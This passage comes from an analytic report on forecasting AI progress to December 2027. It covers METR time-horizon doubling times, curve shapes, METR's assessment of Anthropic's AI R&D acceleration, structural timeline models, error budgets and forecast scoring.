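METR's estimates show how much the starting year matters. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon in March, found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In August, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for the year to date, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run.

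In January 2026 METR recalculated the trend with its revised tasks and published figures for three starting years. The last column below extends each new trend from 12 hours in February 2026.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Horizon in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | about 130 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | about 415 hours |
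| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 2,200 hours |

The doubling time of "about four months" that many forecasters used in 2026 corresponds to the 131 days. Newly released models explain little of the drop from 196 days to 131, because METR had data on models up to late 2025 in both cases. Starting the trend in 2023 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time to 165 days with the old tasks, and the revised tasks shorten it further to 131. The revision made the line steeper by lowering the horizons of early GPT-4 models and raising those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so a slightly different trend. The revision made no difference to the doubling time from 2019 onwards, partly because METR kept the old results for the three models before 2023.

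Rounding the doubling time also matters over 22 months. METR describes 196 days as seven months, but it is closer to 6.4, so the table gives about 130 hours for the long-run trend, compared with 106 hours at exactly seven months.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published a doubling time of 3.6 months, using the suite with much longer tasks. Press reports often omit the years a figure covers. Newsroom America, for example, gives four months as the doubling time on METR's original chart, although METR's headline figure in March 2025 was seven months.

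A later starting year makes sense if developers have changed how they build models, because the older models then provide little evidence about the next ones. But it leaves fewer data points, so each model has more influence on the slope. A forecaster who picks the starting year by looking for where the chart steepens will also find a steep trend even if the steep part is partly luck.

One response is to choose a number between the trends. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra wasn't sure whether the faster recent trend would hold, and chose 24 hours as a median forecast.

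Errors in the human times affect the slope less than they affect the horizons, including the starting value of a projection. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, the base-2 logarithm of every horizon is too high by 1, so the line moves up but its slope stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

### Which models to include

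METR and Epoch AI usually fit their trends to record-setting models, meaning models that scored higher than every earlier release. This suits questions about the best AI available at a given date. But scores depend partly on luck, and keeping only the highest ones tends to select the lucky ones. It also excludes cheaper models, which may matter more to a business that buys AI in bulk.

The alternative is to include every major release by chosen developers. A company that starts releasing models more often then adds more points to the chart, which can influence the fit even if the technology is improving no faster. Forecasters can reduce this problem by calculating a value for each day between releases.

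A trend that combines several companies can hide what happened at each of them. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, separates the record-setting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index by developer. The combined trend became about twice as steep in mid-to-late 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving faster. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar amount only in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead. On this reading, each company accelerated once, and the two breaks don't add up to a fourfold acceleration of the industry. An investor in one developer's shares needs that developer's own trend, which may have a different slope and break from the industry's.

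Developers also have unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses a METR investigation of Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems improving AI systems.) Judging by Anthropic's public models alone, progress could have jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz argues that the internal models rule this out, and that the newest of them raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that METR found progress to be about twice as fast as in the previous twelve months, and that METR attributes most of the continuing speed-up to AI's contribution to research. The public report leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so an outside investor can't repeat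 the calculation.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped curves

A straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes *exponential* growth, in which the doubling time stays constant. METR uses it because an exponential fitted models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbolic curve did. Its researchers also saw no sign of the slowdown that an S-shaped curve would require. Most of the models that now suggest a faster trend came out later, so the comparison doesn't include them.

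On a *hyperbolic* curve, the doubling time keeps shrinking and the curve rises to infinity at a fixed date. Suppose the next doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take a total of 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach about 2,300 hours in December 2027, more than four times the result of a constant 4-month doubling time, and become infinite in June 2029. The curve can be useful before that date even if progress never becomes infinite, but the date depends heavily on the 10% figure, and at 5% it would be 80 months away instead of 40.

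An *S-shaped* curve, or logistic curve, starts out almost exactly like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. With a ceiling of K hours, a starting value of h₀ and an early doubling time of d months, its formula is

h = K / (1 + (K/h₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/d))

While h is far below the ceiling K, the ceiling has almost no effect on the curve, which makes K impossible to estimate from early data. For example, two such curves could both pass through 12 hours in February 2026 with an early doubling time of 4 months, even if one has a ceiling of 500 hours and the other 50,000.

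| Date | Ceiling of 500 hours | Ceiling of 50,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 1.53 hours | 1.50 hours | 1.50 hours |
| February 2026 | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| December 2027 | 263 hours | 537 hours | 543 hours |
| February 2029 | 463 hours | about 5,500 hours | about 6,100 hours |

METR would have to measure a horizon to within 2% to choose between these ceilings from the 2025 figures, and its 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was far wider. Fitting an S-curve to such data still produces a ceiling, but a small change in one model's score can move that ceiling enormously. METR rejects the logistic curve for this reason. Growth may still have a ceiling, but it can't be estimated from the horizons before growth slows.

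Any claim about the shape of progress depends on the scale used to measure it. An hour of human time is always the same length, so a time horizon can literally grow exponentially. But if Lewis is right that no measure of AI capability has equal units, nobody can say that capability itself grows exponentially. A forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting only the time horizon, but an investor then has to work out separately what longer horizons are worth.

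### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Adding adjustable numbers to a curve can always bring it closer to past data, so a close fit is weak evidence that the curve will predict well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) instead compared curves by how well they predicted results they hadn't been fitted to. It used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

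Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, including a single straight line, a line with one break, a hyperbolic curve, and two separate lines for reasoning models and other models. (Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer.) Epoch AI had taken logarithms of METR's horizons, so a straight line there means exponential growth. To test the curves, it fitted each one to the early models and measured the errors in predicting the later ones, then added one more model to the early group and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

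Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. On these three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The result held whether Epoch AI used record-setting models or major releases, and whether it counted releases or days.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not concentrated their reinforcement learning on tasks with these limits. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in the trend.

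These results favour the shorter doubling times over the 7-month one for the projection to December 2027, at least for programming and mathematics. They don't show that the doubling time will keep shrinking. The two-line description changes pace once, in 2024, and has a constant rate after that, but on each measure several curves that accelerate continuously predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The three accelerating measures are also not fully independent evidence, because they all draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and developers have trained their models hardest.

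### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published pretraining losses for its models. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the figures for 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested all of them on the same text, taken from its own code and held back from training. A fixed test like this avoids many of the difficulties with time horizons, because it doesn't require timing humans on tasks or creating new tasks as models improve.

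Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined lines to the loss, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithm is natural, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% after. At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the computing power and data used in training, would have suggested a slowing decline.

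The steep line covers only nine months and a single company. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, called Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the break in the trend came from a backlog of improvements arriving together, and it would be a mistake to extend the steep line for long.

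A rough calculation partly supports this explanation. The decline averages about 0.059 a year over the two slow years and the nine fast months together. That is 2.7 times the old rate, compared with 7.1 times for the fast months alone, and the old rate is too low if it includes two years of failed attempts. More models from OpenAI would help settle the question, because the decline should slow again if it was a catch-up rather than a lasting acceleration.

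Even if the faster fall in loss lasts, time horizons might not lengthen at the same pace. Kaplan describes loss as a good predictor of a model's strength after pretraining, but it leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning. The capability indices have not shown the same break in trend. According to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. A model could then predict text much better than its predecessor but gain less from thinking for longer. METR presented this as a hypothesis, in a note it had checked less thoroughly than its usual reports.

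A forecaster therefore can't apply the factor of seven to the time horizon. Doing so would shorten a 7-month doubling time to one month and put the December 2027 horizon at about 50 million hours, or 25,000 years of full-time work.

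## Estimating how wrong the extended trend could be

The projections for December 2027 range from under three weeks of human work to nearly five months. They differ only in the doubling time, because all of them start from a 12-hour horizon and assume a constant pace. A forecaster can judge how wrong they could be by expressing each possible error in doublings. A horizon that is wrong by a factor of F is wrong by log₂(F) doublings, and multiplying that by the doubling time gives the number of months by which the forecast is early or late.

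### Error in the starting value

The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is about 12 times the lower, a difference of 3.6 doublings. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, so the interval spans about 13 months of progress. Two forecasters who accept METR's measurement and its trend could therefore disagree by more than a year about when AI will complete month-long tasks.

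The interval is also lopsided. Compared with a forecast that starts from 12 hours, each milestone will arrive about four months later if the true horizon was 5.3 hours, and about nine months earlier if it was 66 hours.

An error in the starting value shifts the whole forecast by a fixed number of doublings, while the effect of an error in the doubling time grows every month. Forecasts with doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months move apart by 0.135 doublings a month, so they take 27 months to differ by as much as the two ends of the interval for the starting value. Before about May 2028, the starting value is therefore the larger source of uncertainty. But this comparison takes its starting value from a single model. Fitting a line through many models averages out much of the random error in each measurement, but not any error they all share.

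Errors in the human task times could cause a shared error in the horizon estimates. METR treats the time for each task as exactly known, although it may come from two or three people, or from an expert's guess. In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler treated the times as uncertain and carried that uncertainty through to the horizons and doubling times. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

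A systematic error would matter more. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. This is equivalent to four months of progress at the latest pace. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, equivalent to up to two months of progress.

Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but even a change that small compounds over a long projection. Lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 months to just under 4 lowers the December 2027 figure from about 830 hours to 565.

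ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might change the slope. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them sooner than a typical professional. Suppose the recorded times are right for 4-minute tasks, but tasks recorded at 12 hours would take a typical professional 18 hours. Recorded progress from 4 minutes to 12 hours would then be 8.1 doublings instead of 7.5, and the true doubling time would be 7% shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

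The choice of statistical formula also affects the level. METR's formula lets each model's success rate fall at its own speed as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian found that a version with one speed for all models made better predictions on 11 of 12 accuracy measures. Neither version uses the models' release dates, so neither assumes the exponential trend that appears in the results.

### Limits on compute, power, chips and money

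Past progress depended partly on developers using more computing power every year. Forecasters often use a measure called *effective compute*, which is the computing used in training multiplied by the gain from improved algorithms. Suppose, with invented figures, that training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms triple the effect. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, or about 3.6 doublings. If shortages reduce the growth in training compute to twofold, effective compute grows only sixfold, or about 2.6 doublings. A time horizon that had doubled every 4 months would then take about 5.5 months to double, if it depends on effective compute as before. The real slowdown would probably be larger, since researchers also need computing power to test new methods.

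Money is one possible limit on the trend. In 2026, individual AI companies were getting data-centre campuses that each draw about one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A five-gigawatt campus would cost about $200 billion at rough 2025 prices, with $140 billion going to computing equipment and the rest to buildings, cooling and power supply. A company that raises the money still needs the chips and a connection to enough electricity. Developers will train models through 2027 on systems completed in 2026, so these limits matter more for forecasts of 2028 and later than for December 2027.

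Another argument for a slowdown is that developers at first used far less computing for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, so they could increase it quickly by shifting computing between the two. If reinforcement learning's share of training compute rises from 1% to 10% and then to 50%, it grows fiftyfold while the total stays the same. From 50% it can at most double before the total has to grow. On this argument, the fast trend since 2024 is a one-time gain that moves the older trend forward by less than a year, after which the older, slower pace returns.

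The timing only partly fits this explanation. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, puts the start of the faster trend before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Several models that did not reason at length were already on the faster trend. One reply is that developers may have used reinforcement learning earlier without producing long reasoning, particularly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at programming. Epoch AI also notes that developers increased reinforcement learning, lengthened models' reasoning and let them use more computing per answer within the same few months, so the effects of these changes cannot be separated in the data.

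The speedup has also lasted longer than a brief catch-up would, since METR still measured a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026. But a slowdown may still come. *METR Time Horizons* includes a scenario in which the doubling time returns to 7 months by the end of 2026. If Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon doubles every 4 months until December 2026 and every 7 months after that, it reaches about 220 hours in December 2027 instead of 540. The unbroken trend would have reached 220 hours five months earlier.

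Developers may also slow down on purpose. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), citing Ars Technica, reported on 1 December that Anthropic had postponed its next training run and introduced a two-week waiting period for AI self-improvement. If every leading developer stopped for three months, the best available model would reach a forecast level about three months late. If only one stopped, a competitor might still set the next record on schedule, and the effect on an investor would depend on which company's shares they held.

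### METR's assessment of Anthropic

*Research feedback*, in which AI systems speed up AI progress by doing AI research, would push the trend in the opposite direction. The best outside evidence about it comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The investigators did not try Anthropic's unreleased models themselves.

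Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. This range is their judgement based on all the evidence, including interviews and internal metrics, not a statistical confidence interval. The public evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

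| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other assumptions in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the result also changed with assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The figure of 1.4 is also hard to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models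 to benchmarks less than other developers do.

A slow period before late 2025 could also make the later pace look faster than it is. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests this may apply to Claude Mythos, because Anthropic had been behind on the Epoch index and may have just caught up. Todd also suggests that Anthropic may have made an unusually large increase in training compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. That would bring future progress forward without permanently speeding it up. METR, which had access to the internal figures, confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the speed-up.

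AI's share of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR thinks other factors were probably important in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

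Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, which is a good reason to take its judgement seriously, but the wide range around that judgement should not be narrowed.

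An earlier episode shows how much can depend on access to private information. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, Brinsa writes. The central estimate there was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The difference from 2 is trivial for a forecast, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

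METR's finding does not justify halving the 3.6-month doubling time. The speed-up was already happening in the year before Kinniment and colleagues published that figure, so the figure may already reflect part of it. The finding also concerns one company and an index of well-specified tasks, while models remain weaker on tasks that require judgement. To allow for research feedback, a forecaster would need to estimate how much faster progress will become from now on, which depends on why it accelerated.

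### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have multiplied its researchers' effective labour by much more than two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence. The argument starts from effective compute, which grows through larger training runs and better methods. AI research assistants improve the methods. If the growth in training compute has not accelerated, better methods must account for all the extra progress.

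Let s be the share of past growth, measured in doublings, that came from better methods. If the overall pace rises by a factor of A, the pace of improvement in methods must rise by

(A − 1 + s) / s

With A = 2, this is 3 if methods accounted for half of past growth and 2.5 if they accounted for two-thirds. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 is reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

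Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so doubling their labour does not double their discoveries. Cotra uses a simple *Cobb–Douglas* model, a standard formula in economics for output that depends on two inputs:

pace of discovery = L^w × K^(1 − w)

Here L is labour, K is the computing used for experiments, and w is the importance of labour. If the two inputs matter equally, w is 0.5. With no extra computing, labour then has to rise fourfold to double the pace and ninefold to triple it. These increases depend heavily on w.

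| Importance of labour (w) | Labour needed to double the pace | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |

Finally, Cotra allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, and Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to make up for it. AI therefore has to contribute more after several months than it did at first to sustain the higher pace, so Cotra replaces the range of four to nine with roughly ten. This is like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside the company. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because they would have to coordinate their work.

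The reasoning is sound given its assumptions, but it magnifies any error in METR's estimate. If methods supplied half of past growth and w is 0.5, an overall speed-up of 1.3 requires 2.6 times as much labour, while a speed-up of 3 requires 25 times as much. These figures leave out the adjustment for harder ideas and assume that AI caused the whole acceleration.

Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate is close to the average speed-up of about twelve times that Anthropic's staff reported from the best internal model. That agreement adds little support, because the reports came from informal emoji polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. The reports also covered only people's own work, and an experiment that takes an hour to set up instead of a day may still wait a week for computing power.

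People can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. Participants in METR's study of early 2025 overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average (METR, 2026). A twelvefold speed-up means that tasks take 92% less time. If the true saving were 40 points lower, at 52%, the speed-up would be only about twofold. AI tools have improved greatly since that study, so this is not an estimate of the true figure, but it shows that ordinary errors of perception can greatly change a large reported speed-up.

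### Shorter timelines and an intelligence explosion

If each improvement in AI speeds up the research that produces the next, progress may keep accelerating. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of this kind leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's report strong evidence for shorter timelines, because AI may fully automate AI research sooner than people expected. Davidson considers it moderate evidence for an *intelligence explosion*, in which progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence with no increase in computing power.

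When AI speeds up AI research, the effect on the trend depends on how large a further improvement each improvement leads to. Suppose each one is 0.8 times as large as the one before. The gains shrink, and their total is five times the original improvement. If each is 1.2 times as large, the gains keep growing until something stops them. AI research speeds up at first in both cases, so an early speed-up doesn't show which one applies.

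Davidson breaks the feedback into stages. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. A moderate rise in capability seems to have produced a large rise in labour, so Davidson now thinks that link is much stronger than before. The link from effort back to capability looks only slightly stronger, because AI's contribution to labour can explain most of the acceleration.

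The step from labour to total effort is doubtful because experiments also need computing power. Some economists hold that when one input grows quickly and the other doesn't, the slower input limits overall progress. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in compute, which Davidson takes as evidence against the strongest versions of this view. But a shortage of compute could limit progress later. Some improved methods may also work only in very large training runs, so researchers could not discover them by working faster on small ones. METR saw no bottleneck ahead, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

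Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast. A time horizon that doubles every 4 months would then double every 1.3 to 2 months. A forecaster can model this as a single change of slope at an uncertain date, but an explosion requires a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking. The two models produce very different forecasts for 2028, and METR's report doesn't show which is right.

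### The AI Futures Project's forecast

A *structural model* tries to predict a trend from its causes instead of extending it directly. The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, built the best-known example in this field. Its model represents the growth of effective compute, when AI can take over coding and research, and the extra speed this automation brings. The forecaster assigns a range to each uncertain quantity, and the computer runs the model many times with different values from those ranges to produce a range of dates.

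Such a model makes its assumptions visible, but its dates depend heavily on them. The AI Futures Project's unified model, introduced in *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it projected less speed-up from AI before then. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update added new models and adopted METR's revised tasks. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the 80% horizon he thought full automation of coding would require, from three years of human work to one.

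The assumed acceleration matters as much as those inputs. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour. If that horizon kept doubling every 4 months, it would reach one working year (2,000 hours) in about October 2029. Reaching it by mid-2028 therefore requires the doubling time to shrink.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead later acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. They came to prefer *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If this difference doubles regularly, an uplift of 1.5 grows to 2, then 3, then 5. This method avoids the problem of very long tasks, but it requires knowing how much AI actually helps.

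After METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. It then forecast when a *superhuman AI researcher* would arrive, defining this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

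| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Structural model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Linear trend in research taste, the ability to choose good research | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |

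After weighing these methods, all the forecasters thought such a system would probably arrive during 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If an investor puts the chance of such a slowdown at 30%, and thinks it would rule out the stronger system before 2028, the range falls to between 25% and 46%.

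The February date deserves particular caution. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 was below 4% in even the fastest version of the model. The forecasters obtained the new date by keeping only the model's runs that matched METR's result. Research taste in those runs was usually high by September 2026, and in the median run it equalled that of a median human researcher. That is hard to reconcile with the weak results on METR's judgement tasks.

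An unexpected measurement can mean that the model was wrong, that the measurement is too high, or both. Suppose METR's evidence is ten times as likely if the true speed-up is at least 1.7 as it is if the speed-up is smaller. A forecaster who started at 4% would then move to about 29%, because the odds rise from 1:24 to 10:24. A forecaster who distrusted the old model and started at 30% would move to 81%. One reason for distrust, which Mowshowitz points out, is that Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 six weeks before METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues could not settle why their model had been wrong, and treating the 1.7 as exact hides that uncertainty.

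### Combining the errors into a range

An *error budget* lists each source of error with its size, so a forecaster can see which ones matter. This one is for a trend that starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every 4 months, reaching about 540 hours in December 2027. The assumptions about a pause and research feedback are illustrative.

| Source of error | Assumption | Change in doublings | Horizon in December 2027 |
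|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 5.3 or 66 hours | −1.2 or +2.5 | 240 or 3,000 hours |
| Human task times | wrong by a factor of 2.3 | −1.2 or +1.2 | 240 or 1,250 hours |
| Doubling time | 7 or 3.6 months | −2.4 or +0.6 | 106 or 830 hours |
| Deliberate slowdown | three-month pause by all developers | −0.75 | 320 hours |
| Research feedback | progress 1.5 times as fast throughout 2027 | +1.5 | 1,500 hours |

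Adding up all the changes in one direction would exaggerate the range, because independent errors seldom all reach their extremes together. The usual approximation is to square each change, add the squares and take the square root. This gives about 3.0 doublings downwards and 3.2 upwards, a range of about 70 to 5,000 hours, or from under two weeks to two and a half years of working time. The range has no exact probability, since some of its parts are 95% intervals and others are guesses. A return to 7-month doublings after 2026 has no row of its own because the row for the doubling time already covers a slower trend, and a second row would count the same risk twice.

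A single range also doesn't show how much models of progress disagree. A forecaster can instead give each model a weight and calculate the probability of the outcome that matters. The weights here are invented. On the accelerating curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Each forecast has a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, so about two-thirds of outcomes fall within a factor of 2.8 of the central figure.

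| Model | Weight | Central forecast | Chance of exceeding 160 hours | Chance of exceeding 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-month doubling time | 30% | 106 hours | 35% | 0.2% |
| 4-month doubling time | 50% | 540 hours | 88% | 10% |
| Accelerating curve | 20% | 2,300 hours | 99% | 55% |
| Weighted total | 100% | | 74% | 16% |

A horizon of one working month is fairly likely under most reasonable weights. The chance of a one-year horizon depends much more on the weight given to the accelerating curve, which contributes two-thirds of it. An investor whose bet pays only if AI can do year-long tasks by December 2027 is therefore betting mainly on acceleration, and should spend more effort examining the evidence for research feedback than estimating the exact doubling time.

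All the models on such a list may be wrong. Reserving 10% of the probability for unknown breaks in the trend, such as a new training method or a war that cuts off the supply of chips, turns the 74% into a range of 67% to 77% and the 16% into 15% to 25%. This allowance matters proportionally much more for the unlikely outcome, which often has the largest payoff.

Forecasters can also become too confident by counting related evidence several times. If n measurements are equally reliable and the errors in any two have a correlation of ρ, they provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Three benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 provide only as much as about 1.15. Forecasters should therefore be cautious about treating the three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration as independent. Tasks within a single benchmark can also be related. METR's 228 tasks belong to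 only 79 families of similar tasks, and a model that can do one task in a family is more likely to be able to do the others. The AI Futures Project's dates are not five independent confirmations either, since they draw heavily on data about Anthropic from the same few months.

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to prepare for several scenarios instead of planning around one date, and deciding in advance what evidence would trigger a reassessment. Their examples include AI systems that complete multiweek software projects on their own and the automation of more than half of AI research. Triggers need to stand out from measurement error. An investor who changes the weights after every new model will mostly be reacting to noise, because trends with doubling times of 4 and 7 months diverge by a factor of only about 1.6 over six months, while the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone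 spans a factor of 12.

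## Checking earlier forecasts against what happened

Nobody can yet check the forecasts for December 2027, but the dates of many older forecasts have passed. Comparing them with what happened shows whether forecasters have tended to expect too much or too little, and so whether a new forecast needs adjusting. The record is short, however, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can tell whether events that forecasters call 80% likely happen 80% of the time.

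### How to score a forecast

A forecaster first has to fix the question, the deadline and the source of the answer. "AI will get much better at mathematics" can never be clearly wrong. "A model will score at least 90% on FrontierMath by 31 December 2026, according to Epoch AI" has a definite answer. The forecaster then gives a probability, and after the deadline anyone can apply a scoring rule. The most common rule is the *Brier score*:

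score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The scores for several questions are averaged, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes ten of Cotra's forecasts for 2026, two in each of five categories such as video and game design. In each pair, Cotra gave one task about an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of the year, and a harder one about a 20% chance. An 80% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a 20% forecast scores the reverse. If AI manages four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones, as the probabilities imply, the average score is 0.16. If AI manages all ten, the average is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

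The rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster's true belief is q but the stated probability is p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

A forecast of a quantity needs a distribution, because a single number doesn't show how surprised the forecaster should be by a different result. Cotra's median for METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. These percentiles amount to three yes-or-no forecasts: an 80% chance of exceeding 15 hours, 50% of exceeding 24 and 20% of exceeding 40. Their average Brier score is 0.11 if the result falls between 15 and 40 hours, and 0.31 if it falls outside that range.

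### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

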